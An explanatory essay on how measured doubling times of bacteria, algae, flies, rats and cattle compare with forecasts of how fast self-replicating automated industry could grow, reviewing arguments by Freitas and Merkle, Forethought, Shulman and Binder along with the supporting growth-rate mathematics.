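# Biological and molecular-manufacturing replication rates as bounds on machine doubling time

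## Doubling time, self-replication and what one system's speed can prove about another

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself. In many proposals, the machine is a set of mines, factories and robots that together can make more of every item in the set. The mathematician John von Neumann began developing a theory of such systems in the late 1940s. In 1980, a NASA study outlined a 100-ton factory that would copy itself on the Moon in about a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) surveys this and many other designs. The recent interest comes from forecasts about AI, because if software could do the work of factory staff, industry would need only machines to make more machines.

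How much self-replicating machinery would matter depends on how fast it could multiply. Some bacteria double in minutes and rats in weeks, while recent estimates for a fully automated industry are about a year. The question is whether the rate at which living things multiply, or the rate projected for the very small machines some engineers have proposed, is any guide to how fast self-reproducing industry could grow.

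### Growth rate and doubling time

Take a stock of N things (cells, robots, dollars' worth of machinery) that grows in proportion to its own size. After a time t it has reached N(t) = N(0)e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(rT) equals 2, so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

| Doubling time | Growth rate r | The same rate per year | Time to grow a millionfold |
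|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2.08 per hour | about 18,200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.693 per day | 253 | 20 days |
| 6 weeks | 0.116 per week | 6.0 | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.693 per year | 0.693 | 20 years |

A stock growing at a continuous rate of 0.693 per year grows by 100 per cent over the year, not 69.3 per cent, because whatever is added in January contributes to growth by February.

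Nothing keeps doubling at a constant rate for long. If a bacterium with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kg doubled every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth after about 44 hours. A doubling time therefore describes growth only until food, space or ore runs short. *Growthcurver*, a software package for analysing microbial growth, uses the same formula to calculate the shortest doubling time a population could achieve with no restrictions on its growth.

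### Four kinds of time

A replicator is any system that makes a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Writers describe a replicator's speed using four different measures of time, often under the same name.

The *copy time* is how long a replicator takes to build one copy once it has started. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, analyses it for molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of nanometre-scale machines to build products by placing molecules at chosen positions. The copy time depends on the number of assembly steps in the design and the number of steps per second that the machine's builders can carry out. Adding builders therefore does not always shorten the copy time. A machine with two arms works twice as fast as a machine with one, but if the second arm doubles the number of steps in the design, the copy time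 does not change. Hall finds that specialised units do help, as on an assembly line, because they are simpler and faster.

The *generation time* is the average interval between the birth of a parent and the birth of its offspring, so it includes the time the parent takes to mature. Öcal and Stumpf (2025), in *The two-clock problem in population dynamics*, describe populations as running on two clocks, one in generations and one in ordinary time. Over n generations a population grows by a factor of R₀ⁿ, where R₀ is the average number of offspring per individual. Over a time t it grows by a factor of e^(rt), where r is the growth rate, so the *doubling time of the population* is (ln 2)/r.

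If every generation takes the same time G, then R₀ = e^(rG), a relation that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies to epidemics. The doubling time is therefore T = G × ln 2 / ln R₀. A dividing bacterium leaves two cells, so its doubling time equals its generation time, and microbiologists use the two terms as synonyms. This is a mistake for systems where R₀ is not 2. An infection that each patient passes to eight others doubles in a third of a generation, while a population whose members leave 1.2 successors each needs 3.8 generations.

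Real generations vary in length. For lengths τ with distribution f(τ), the Euler–Lotka equation fixes the growth rate:

R₀ ∫ f(τ) e^(−rτ) dτ = 1

Suppose half of all cells divide after one hour and the other half after three. The mean division time is two hours, but the equation gives a doubling time of about 1 hour 49 minutes, because the fast cells already have descendants by the time the slow ones divide.

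A machine that builds copies faster can still multiply more slowly if its copies take longer to start working. One imaginary machine takes a week to build a copy, and each copy starts work at once. Another takes a day, but every new machine first sits idle for 30 days while it waits for foundations, a power line and calibration. If we start with one new machine of each kind, after twelve weeks there are 4,096 of the slow builders and 331 of the fast ones. In the long run, the slow builders double every 7 days and the fast ones every 8.5.

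Freitas and Merkle illustrate how a delay before reproduction slows growth with Fibonacci's rabbits, a puzzle from 1202 in which each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The population eventually grows by a factor of 1.618 a month instead of 2, so it doubles every 1.44 months. They calculate that after twenty cycles, replicators that start replicating at birth number about a million, those that wait one cycle about ten thousand, and those that wait two cycles about a thousand. Humans wait far longer, with girls taking about 17 times as long to reach puberty as they spent in the womb.

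The order in which machines build their copies also affects how fast their numbers grow. A NASA paper, *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems* (Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, 1983), compared schedules in which each machine makes only two copies. By the same cut-off time, there were 127 machines if each built both copies at once and 33 if each built them one after the other. Part of this difference comes from higher throughput, since building two copies in the time of one requires twice the throughput.

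Published tables of "replication times" are therefore awkward to use. Freitas and Merkle's table, which covers 126 species and a handful of artificial systems, uses the interval between divisions for bacteria, gestation for mammals and birds, and the age at first flowering for trees. It therefore lists nine months for humans. The bacterial entries are doubling times, but comparing the mammals and trees with them requires adding maturation and number of offspring.

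The last of the four is the *doubling time of a mixed stock*, such as an economy. Capital means the machines, buildings and infrastructure that produce other goods, including more capital. Hardly any single item could copy itself, so Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated industry, measures growth in "robot doubling times", the time the world's whole stock of robots and other actuators takes to double.

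A machine can quickly earn back its price even when the whole capital stock is slow to double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. He estimates that the automated economy would take about a year to double, because it must also double its power stations, smelters and buildings. His method goes back to von Neumann, who worked out how to compute the fastest balanced growth rate of an economy that reinvests all its output, now called the von Neumann growth rate. If the economy reinvests only half its output, Binder's doubling time rises to 20 months.

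Even for one factory, doubling time depends on when new capital is put to use. Suppose a stock of capital produces its own value in new capital every year. If the new equipment starts work only at the end of the year, the stock doubles in a year, which is how Forethought calculates it. If each piece of equipment starts work on the day it arrives, growth is continuous, r is 1 per year, and doubling takes a little over eight months. Freitas and Merkle find the same difference for replicators, whose growth per cycle rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.718 as finished parts of the half-built daughter start working sooner.

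### Feedstock and closure

A replicator's growth rate can't be interpreted without knowing its feedstock, the materials it takes in. Freitas and Merkle call neglecting this the "Fallacy of the Substrate". In their best example, from the 1980 NASA study, robots that are complete except for a fuse arrive on one conveyor belt and fuses arrive on another. A working robot copies itself by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. This is true self-replication by Freitas and Merkle's definition, since the output is identical to the machine that made it. But almost all the work took place in whatever factory supplied the 99.99%-complete robots, so the doubling time doesn't indicate how fast a machine that has to start with ore could replicate.

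Biological replicators can also depend on their surroundings for fast copying. In the 1960s the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman gave the RNA of a small virus, 4,500 units long, a constant supply of loose building blocks and of the enzyme that copies it. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 units had taken over. They copied themselves very fast but could not survive outside the test tube. Whole bacteria depend on their surroundings too, though less severely. *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times* (Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) gives measured doubling times for one strain of 17–18 minutes in a rich broth and 51–54 minutes in a minimal medium at the same temperature. In the wild the species may need about 15 hours, according to an indirect estimate in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018),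 based on the rate at which mutations accumulate.

A factory's feedstock depends on where one draws the boundary. The parts plant in Darbro and von Tiesenhausen's outline takes in sheets, bars, ingots and castings. The whole system includes the mine and processing plant that produce these materials, so its feedstock is raw rock, and its doubling time has to include the time needed to build a second mine.

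Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can supply itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-total closure as the most critical issue for self-replication, and counts the tools that make the parts as well as the parts. Freitas and Merkle report that parts that must still come from outside are called "vitamin parts", and that microelectronics are the foremost example. Without full closure, a replicator's growth also depends on how fast its suppliers grow. A replicator that makes 96 per cent of itself and buys its chips might double every month for a while. Once it takes every chip its suppliers can make, it grows only as fast as the chip industry does, unless its designers find a way round the shortage.

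### Existence proofs, floors and forecasts

An existence proof is a single real case showing that something is physically possible. Hall treats living cells as one, as evidence that self-replication can happen at all. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineering argument of the same form about closure, a system's ability to make all its own equipment: the factories of the United States, taken together, evidently can produce more factories, or there would be none. This shows that industry can achieve closure with human workers, but leaves open whether machines could do so alone. An existence proof shows only what is possible under the conditions of its case. A bacterium that doubles in 20 minutes proves that some arrangement of matter can do so in warm broth when its only product is more bacteria, but a system that makes steel beams might not be able to double that fast.

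A floor on doubling time is the shortest doubling time that a given limit allows. Establishing one takes an argument that covers every system of the kind in question, based for example on the energy available or how quickly material can move. Examples can't establish a floor, because something faster than the fastest known organism may be possible. They can only rule out floors that are too high. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, so any floor above 20 minutes for physical systems in general must be wrong.

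For a forecast that machines will reach some speed to be right, somebody must also have a design that works on an available feedstock and a reason to build it. If the forecast gives a date, the engineering must be finished by then.

Doubling time, self-replication and what one system's speed can prove about another are easy to confuse. Forethought calls fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, a "proof of concept", then gives days or weeks as an "upper bound" on how fast robot doublings could become. Taken literally, an upper bound on speed is a minimum doubling time, which the fruit fly example cannot establish. Freitas and Merkle look at similar data and call organisms "useful benchmarks of the minimum performance" to expect from artificial replicators, which is closer to a forecast and treats biological speed as a lower bound.

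This material contains four positions on machine doubling times. Forethought argues from biological examples that robots and factories could eventually double in days or weeks, though it expects doubling to take about a year at first. Freitas and Merkle expect molecular-manufacturing machines to copy themselves in around 1,000 seconds, as fast as cells or faster. Binder uses US industry accounts instead of biology and estimates a doubling time of about a year with existing production methods. The fourth position is that growth rates do not carry over from organisms to machines, because the two differ in feedstock, structure and product.

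## Measured doubling times, from bacteria to rats

*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from salt-marsh mud, doubles faster than almost any other organism. Eagon (1962) measured a generation time of 9.8 minutes at 37 °C in brain heart infusion, a rich broth of animal tissue extracts, with 1.5 per cent sea salt. The paper, *Pseudomonas natriegens, a marine bacterium*, uses the species' older name.

Baumann (1974), a bacteriologist, wrote to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had heard of a failed attempt to repeat Eagon's result, and that many related strains took 28 to 40 minutes to double. The letter is weak evidence against Eagon's result because those strains were grown in a different broth at 28 °C, and temperature strongly affects how fast these bacteria grow. A strain of *Vibrio alginolyticus*, from the same genus, divides every 10 or 11 minutes at 39 °C but only once an hour at 21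 °C.

Later measurements support Eagon's figure, but only as a brief peak.

### How microbiologists measure growth

The usual method is to put a few cells into fresh medium and record how cloudy it becomes as they multiply. *A Ubiquitously Conserved Cyanobacterial Protein Phosphatase Essential for High Light Tolerance* uses a typical version, fitting an exponential curve to the early readings, while the culture is still thin, and calculating the doubling time from that curve. The method is meant to capture only the fastest growth, so it excludes the wait before the cells start dividing and the slowdown once they become crowded.

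*High Substrate Uptake Rates Empower Vibrio natriegens as Production Host* (Hoffart, Grenz and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the measured doubling time depends on which stretch of growth is chosen. In a shaken flask of salted broth, the bacterium doubled in 15.4 minutes during its fastest hour of growth. With fewer cells and filtered broth, the time fell to 13.1 minutes in one manufacturer's broth and 11.7 in another's. The commonly quoted figure of 9.4 minutes comes from the highest momentary growth rate in the 11.7-minute cultures. In a stirred and aerated tank, the doubling time was 17.8 minutes.

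Lee and Ostrov (2019) measured the doubling time of *V. natriegens* at 37 °C in a different salted broth. The cloudiness of bulk cultures gave 15.2 minutes, and a microscope film of 21 individual cells gave 14.8 minutes. The two methods agree once growth is steady, but they can differ before then because cloudiness mostly tracks total cell mass, the film tracks divisions, and cells can grow without dividing. A doubling time of about 10 minutes is therefore real for *V. natriegens*, but 15 minutes is a fairer figure for what it can sustain for an hour.

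Both numbers depend on food that already contains most of what a cell needs. When the cells had to make their own amino acids and vitamins from glucose and mineral salts, Hoffart and colleagues measured 25 minutes at best, and Lee and Ostrov measured 31. Without oxygen, the doubling time on glucose rose to 45 minutes. With galactose as the only food, it was nearly four hours.

### What happens as a culture fills its vessel

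Hoffart and colleagues also tracked bacteria in a tank that started with 10 grams of glucose per litre. The bacteria barely grew for two hours, then doubled every 28 minutes, and reached 4.2 grams of cells (dry weight) per litre five hours after the start. They could not have grown much more on that glucose, since each gram yielded only about 0.38 grams of cells.

A simple textbook model of this slowdown is the logistic equation,

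dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of cells, r their growth rate when uncrowded, and K the largest number the vessel can support. The doubling time at any moment is then ln 2 / [r(1 − N/K)]. If a bacterium doubles in 10 minutes in an almost empty flask, it does so at a rate of once every 20 minutes when the flask is half full, and once every 100 minutes when it is 90 per cent full. The formula has no separate terms for food, oxygen or waste, and real cultures often depart from it.

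Cultures that live on light slow down differently, because the vessel receives a fixed amount of light and the cells in a thick culture shade one another. Ungerer, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins*, grew *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium (a bacterium that photosynthesises). It grew exponentially at first, then linearly once the culture thickened, adding about 1.1 grams per litre each day regardless of the number of cells. At that rate, a culture with 0.5 grams per litre needs 11 hours to double, and one with 2 grams per litre needs 44.

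Part of that later weight was also glycogen, a stored sugar, rather than working machinery. Glycogen made up less than 1 per cent of the cells' dry weight during fast growth, but 36 per cent by the third day. This would register as growth if the culture were weighed, although the share of each cell that could produce new cell material was shrinking.

A culture's average growth rate can fall well below its peak within a day. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (Yu, Liberton and colleagues, 2015) reported a shortest doubling time of 1.9 hours for the same strain. At that rate, a culture would grow about 340-fold in 16 hours. In the paper's 16-hour experiment, dry weight rose less than sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.87 milligrams per millilitre, an average of one doubling every 5.8 hours.

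Outside the laboratory, predators, cold spells and long periods without food also slow population growth. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in broth, but its doubling time in the wild is estimated at about 15 hours.

### How *E. coli* divides faster than it copies its genome

A bacterium copies its circular chromosome from a single starting point, the origin, using two sets of enzymes that move in opposite directions. At about 1,000 DNA letters per second each, they need about 40 minutes to copy the 4.6 million letters of *E. coli* (Ramming, Stukenberg et al., 2024, *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens*). *E. coli* can still double in 20 minutes because it starts each round of copying before the previous one has finished.

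If there were no delay between the end of copying and division, a cell that takes 40 minutes to copy its chromosome could still divide every 20 minutes, because rounds of copying overlap and one finishes every 20 minutes. The cell's mother began copying the chromosome 20 minutes before the cell was born, so the cell inherits a half-copied chromosome with two origins. At birth, it starts a new round at both origins. Twenty minutes later the older round finishes, leaving two complete chromosomes, each already half copied by the newer round. The cell then divides, and each daughter takes one.

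More rounds overlap when the delay before division is included. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, an essay for general readers, puts the number at up to a dozen at once. A car plant works similarly, in that each car might spend a day on the line but a finished one can leave every minute. Unlike the plant, the bacterium passes its half-finished work on to its daughters, so they never start with an empty line.

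*V. natriegens* must also overlap its rounds of DNA copying, because at the same copying speed the larger of its two chromosomes would take about 27 minutes. When Ramming and colleagues joined the two chromosomes into one, the bacterium still grew rapidly, which suggests that the split genome is not why it grows so fast. Asimov Press describes a similar experiment on a slow strain of *E. coli*, in which two extra origins cut the doubling time only from an hour to 56 minutes. Copying DNA seems to slow fast bacteria only slightly compared with the time they need to make ribosomes, the molecular machines that build their proteins.

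Human cells copy their DNA one round at a time. According to Asimov Press, even the fastest-dividing cells take about eight hours to copy it and spend roughly another 15 hours in the stages before and after.

### Growth from light and carbon dioxide

Cyanobacteria and algae grow more slowly than *V. natriegens* does in broth, but they start from much simpler materials. Ungerer and colleagues measured a doubling time of 1.5 hours for UTEX 2973 at 42 °C, in light about as strong as midday sun and in gas with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, over a hundred times the share in ordinary air. Yu's 1.9 hours, measured in the same laboratory three years earlier, was partly limited by equipment that could supply only a third as much light.

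A green alga, *Picochlorum celeri*, grows nearly as fast. It doubles in about two hours in bright light and seawater medium, according to *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*, and is adapted to temperatures of about 35–40 °C. Both organisms grow about as fast as baker's yeast, which lives on sugar.

Most of their relatives are slower. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* lists strains of one genus with doubling times from 1.5 to 11.8 hours, and warns that differences in light, temperature and equipment make them hard to compare. But equipment can't explain all of the variation. UTEX 2973 and a sister strain differ by only 55 single letters of DNA and a couple of larger changes, yet when Ungerer and colleagues grew each strain in its own best conditions, the sister strain took 4.9 hours to double.

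### Plants and animals

For larger organisms, biologists usually calculate a doubling time from births and deaths instead of observing a population double. Forethought gives doubling times of days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats in good conditions.

Rough calculations suggest that both are reasonable. If a female fly leaves 200 daughters and is two weeks old on average when she produces them, the generation-time formula, counting females only, gives 14 × 0.693 / 5.30, or about 1.8 days. If a female rat has her first litter at 12 weeks and another every five weeks, with four daughters in each and no deaths, the population would double in just over four weeks. A doubling time of six weeks leaves some room for deaths and smaller litters.

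Cattle are much slower. A cow typically has her first calf at about two years and one a year after that, and half of the calves are female. If no animal ever died, the herd would grow by a factor of λ each year, where λ² = λ + ½. This gives λ = 1.37, or a doubling time of 2.2 years.

Seed plants can in theory multiply fast because each parent leaves many offspring. If farmers plant once a year and harvest 30 seeds for each one sown, the stock of seed doubles every two and a half months on average. A tree that leaves 1,000 surviving offspring, at an average age of 30, gives a doubling time of three years, even though no individual reproduces that young. Such growth needs empty land. In a mature forest, each tree leaves one successor on average, so the population doesn't grow. Duckweeds, which are small floating plants, can reproduce without seed by budding off daughter plants.

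The masses in the table below are rounded, and the last four rows depend wholly or partly on the assumptions above.

| Organism | Mass of one | Doubling time | Feedstock and temperature | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V. natriegens* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 10 minutes at peak, about 15 for an hour | Salted broth, 37 °C | Gain in biomass; cell division |
| *V. natriegens* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 25–31 minutes | Glucose and mineral salts, 37 °C | Gain in biomass |
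| *E. coli* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | About 20 minutes | Rich broth, about 37 °C | Cell division |
| *S. elongatus* UTEX 2973 | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 1.5 hours | Light, 5% carbon dioxide, mineral salts, 42 °C | Gain in biomass |
| *P. celeri* | 10⁻¹⁴ kg | About 2 hours | Light, carbon dioxide, seawater medium, warm | Population rate |
| Baker's yeast | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ kg | About 2 hours | Sugar and nutrients, about 30 °C | Population rate |
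| Rat | 0.3 kg | About 6 weeks | Ready-made food | Population rate |
| Fruit fly | 10⁻⁶ kg | About 2 days | Ready-made food, warm | Population rate, calculated |
| Annual crop | 10⁻² kg | About 2.5 months | Sunlight, air, water, soil | Population rate, calculated |
| Cow | 600 kg | 2.2 years at best | Grass and feed | Population rate, calculated |
| Tree | 1,000 kg | About 3 years | Sunlight, air, water, soil | Population rate, calculated |

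### How doubling time changes with size

Among animals, a population's maximum growth rate falls roughly as body mass to the power of minus one quarter. Doubling time therefore rises as mass to the power of plus one quarter:

T₂ / T₁ ≈ (M₂ / M₁)^(1/4)

An animal 16 times heavier than another should take about twice as long to double its numbers, and one 10,000 times heavier about ten times as long.

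We can test this by starting from the rat. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so a 300-gram rat is 300,000 times heavier, and the fourth root of 300,000 is 23.4. Dividing the rat's 42 days by 23.4 gives 1.8 days for the fly, the same as the rough calculation from its daughters. The match is closer than we should expect, because warm-blooded animals tend to multiply faster than cold-blooded ones of the same mass, and biologists usually fit the two groups separately. A 600-kilogram cow is 2,000 times heavier than the rat. The fourth root of 2,000 is 6.7, so the predicted doubling time is 281 days, or about nine months. The cow's best case of 2.2 years is almost three times as long, largely because she has one calf at a time instead of a litter.

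The trend also seems to extend to the fastest-growing bacteria, but not to slow ones. A rat is about 3 × 10¹⁴ times heavier than a bacterium, so the trend predicts a bacterial doubling time of 14.5 minutes. That is between the doubling times of *V. natriegens* at its peak and *E. coli*, two of the fastest-growing bacteria known. With both mass and doubling time on logarithmic scales, a straight line from *E. coli* to the rat has a slope of 0.24. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* is also a small bacterium, but Asimov Press gives its doubling time as 24 hours under the best conditions, and a line from there to the rat has a slope of only 0.11. Being small makes very fast growth possible, but many small organisms grow slowly, and doubling times differ by a factor of about a hundred among bacteria of roughly the same size.

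The most common explanation for the trend is metabolic. An animal's total energy use rises roughly as its mass, M, to the power of three quarters, a pattern called Kleiber's law. If a kilogram of tissue takes about the same energy to build in any animal, the time an animal needs to take in the energy to build its own mass is proportional to M / M^(3/4), which is M^(1/4).

Biologists still argue about why energy use should follow that power. One proposal is that large bodies supply their cells through branching networks of vessels, which deliver less per kilogram as the body grows. This can't explain any trend among single cells, which have no such vessels. Another proposal is that a small body has more surface per kilogram through which to take in food and lose heat, and Forethought makes a similar point about machines. But if surface area were all that mattered, growth rate would fall as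 mass to the power of minus one third, and the same calculation from the rat would give bacteria a doubling time of less than a minute.

Some of the trend may have little to do with energy supply. A large animal must go through more stages of growth before it can breed, and large species often have few young and care for them for longer. A cow's doubling time, for example, depends more on her two years of growing up and her single calf than on how quickly she turns grass into tissue.

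## The case that organisms show machines could double in days or weeks

Industry grows far more slowly than almost any organism with enough food and space. The last doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years, according to a Forethought note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and the world economy takes about 15 years to double. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies how AI could affect economic growth, argues that organisms show how much faster industry could grow. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast automated industry might eventually grow.

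### Shulman's argument

Shulman made his case in two interviews, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours in 2024.

He starts with the limit that labour puts on growth. A new factory needs staff, and the human population grows by only about 1 per cent a year, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI systems could operate the machines, growth would depend on how long the whole stock of machines takes to reproduce itself.

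Shulman first estimates the doubling time from costs. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. An industry that doubled every year would have to build a second set of factories within the year, which he thinks could raise its capital costs tenfold. But it would pay no wages, and it would gain from mass production and better designs. He expects these savings to cancel out the extra cost, and tells Patel that the robot industry could then double in months.

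Shulman turns to organisms only after this, to show that no physical law rules out such speeds. In 80,000 Hours he says that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, both on sunlight. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks, and every new fly has legs, wings and a small brain. If the hundredfold increase takes three weeks, the flies double about every three days, and a robot industry that doubled every three months would be nearly thirty times slower. His figure for cyanobacteria is also cautious, because the fastest ones double in 1.5 hours in the laboratory.

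Shulman relies more on organisms in his argument about energy. The best solar panels in sunny places take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as their manufacture used. He thinks another tenfold improvement is plausible, partly because organisms show that it is physically possible, and this would cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. Duckweed shows that a solar-powered system can double in days, but his forecast also depends on engineers finding a way to make solar panels with a tenth of the energy.

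He gives several caveats. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes eat food that something else produced, and the equipment to supply it would take longer to multiply. Cyanobacteria float in water, which makes it hard to bring them nutrients and to extract a product. A fly's brain is a kind of computer, but its connections grow partly at random, so nobody could copy an AI system into it as they would into a chip.

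Wiblin objects that bigger and more complicated organisms double more slowly. He suggests that human populations grow by only about 4 per cent a year even when people are trying hard, which means they double every 18 years. An economy that makes computer chips from many different materials might therefore take years to double, even though bacteria can double much faster.

Shulman accepts that the trend is real but thinks it has two causes that wouldn't apply to machines. One is that large wild animals spend most of their energy finding food, so they can't grow at full speed. Breeders have produced chickens that grow very large in six weeks when food is unlimited. If a 40-gram chick reaches 2.5 kilograms in that time, its mass doubles about once a week. The flock grows more slowly, because hens don't lay until they are about five months old. But if each hen leaves 70 daughters at an average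 age of ten months, the flock can double in about seven weeks, almost as fast as rats that weigh a tenth as much.

The other cause is that humans take many years to learn adult skills, and every child has to start again. A newly built robot could receive a copy of a trained AI system and start work at once, which would remove most of the wait that makes human generations so long.

These answers deal well with body size and childhood, but not fully with Wiblin's worry about variety. Unlike a chicken, which needs feed and a warm shed, a chip factory needs thousands of specialised parts from hundreds of suppliers, and those suppliers must all grow too. We can learn little about how quickly that could happen from well-fed chickens and copied software.

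### Why Davidson and Hadshar chose flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast robots could double at the limits of technology. They begin by arguing that, for growth to be valuable to people, the machines must be able to make the machines that make everything else in a modern economy. A replicator that could only copy itself would be useless for this, however fast it was.

Forethought suggests two ways in which simple, fast replicators might switch from multiplying to building more complex machines. Something like an instinct could trigger the switch under certain conditions, or the replicators could take instructions from AI systems.

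Bacteria double fastest, but Davidson and Hadshar set them aside as perhaps too simple. They look instead for the fastest-multiplying organisms with brains, which can at least respond to what they sense with fairly complex behaviour, and settle on fruit flies. At 29 °C a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair would become 202 flies in eight days, which is a doubling every 1.2 days.

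A fruit fly is weak and not very clever, so they add the rat as a more conservative case, with a doubling time of about six weeks. From these two animals they conclude that robot doublings could eventually take "days or weeks". Davidson returned to the subject in January 2026 in a Forethought podcast interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which covers the case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources might set.

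The weak point in this argument is the choice of animals with brains. If AI systems direct the machines from outside, the machines need a way to receive instructions, which is different from having a brain. Davidson and Hadshar admit that fruit flies may not meet this requirement, because nobody knows how to write a program that a fly's brain would run. Bacteria may be easier to instruct, since biologists routinely insert DNA into them to make them produce a chosen protein.

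The choice of organism largely determines the answer. Cyanobacteria would give doubling times of hours, fruit flies days, rats weeks and cattle years. Davidson and Hadshar pick the middle of this range because they want an organism that can do something besides grow. But neither flies nor rats can make a steel beam, and no organism in the range comes close to making all the machines in an economy.

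### From one year to one week

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling time to be about a year and to shorten as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable data for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 1 to 10 for chemicals. It is 3 for the economy as a whole, although that estimate counts research spending instead of units produced. For robots, they settled on 1 to 5.

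Let k be the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. If the stock begins by doubling once a year, then after n doublings it grows at a rate of

2^(n/k) doublings per year

It reaches one doubling a week when 2^(n/k) equals 52, or when n is 5.7k. By then the stock has grown by a factor of 52^k.

The time this takes depends on how the improvements arrive. Suppose k is 3 and the improvements come in steps, so that the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The stock then takes 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about six years, to reach weekly doubling. If the rate rises smoothly instead, it takes (k / ln 2) × (1 − 1/52), or 4.2 years.

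| Doublings needed to halve cost (k) | Doublings before the stock doubles weekly | Growth in the stock | Time, in steps | Time, smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 52-fold | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 17 | 140,000-fold | 6 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 29 | 380-million-fold | 10 years | 7.1 years |

The early doublings take most of the time. In the stepped version with k = 3, more than five of the six years pass before the doubling time falls below six weeks. The total therefore depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If it took two years instead of one, reaching a one-week doubling time would take about 12 years.

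The formula sets no lower limit on the doubling time. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so in the stepped version growth becomes infinitely fast after 2k years. Evidence for where the acceleration would end has to come from outside the formula, and Davidson and Hadshar use the animals as evidence that it could continue until doubling takes only days or weeks.

The Earth might run out of room first. Forethought checks this by assuming that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That is enough for 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that companies have made so far. Over that much growth, a doubling time of one year would fall to about six days if k is 5 and about nine hours if k is 3. If k is 1, it would fall to less than a second, which is absurd, so the curve can't hold over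 such a range.

The billionfold figure is probably too high. A hundred thousand humanoid robots can't copy themselves without human help, and by the time robots could replace all human labour there would be many more of them. If there were already 10 billion when yearly doublings began, they could multiply only ten-thousandfold before reaching the same limit. The doubling time would then fall to 17 days if k is 3, and to about eight weeks if k is 5, which is at the slow end of "days or weeks".

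Davidson and Hadshar raise another problem themselves. Robots need factories, power stations and other equipment, some of which may improve more slowly than robots do. Suppose robots and power stations each make up half the cost of a new set of machines. Robots halve in cost with every doubling, while power stations take ten doublings to do so, the slow end of the range for energy. After ten doublings, the robots cost almost nothing, but the power stations still cost half their original price. The whole set costs a quarter as much as it did at first, so the doubling time has fallen from a year to three months. If everything had improved as fast as the robots, it would have fallen to under nine hours.

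### Whether evolution's speed is a limit

Forethought called days or weeks an "upper bound" on speed, but some readers thought it should be a lower bound. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time, and compared the claim to treating a cheetah's speed as the limit for a robot. The reader argued that if blind evolution could produce an animal that doubles in days, a very capable designer could probably produce something faster.

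Fruit flies can't establish a minimum doubling time. The phrase makes more sense as a cautious forecast, which assumes machines can match the speeds animals already reach and leaves out anything faster that designers might invent.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives three reasons why evolution falls short of physical limits, which may leave designers room to do better. Evolution spreads improvements slowly, it can only modify designs that already exist, and it struggles with changes that help only when several happen together. The second reason explains why the nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck and back up. The nerve evolved in fish, where that route was short.

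These reasons apply less well to growth than to nerves or bones. Natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants, so a mutation that speeds up reproduction often spreads. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. For fruit flies with two-week generations, that is about 30 years. Flies have existed for many millions of years, so most of the small changes that would make them breed faster have had time to arise and spread.

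But selection in the wild also rewards surviving hunger, cold and predators, and an organism that gave up those defences might grow faster in a safe factory. Evolution also can't easily reach designs that need a different starting point. No organism could turn its leaves into silicon solar panels through a series of small, useful changes. Designers may therefore have more to gain from building a different kind of replicator than from speeding up a fly, and the fly's doubling time is poor evidence of how fast such a replicator would double.

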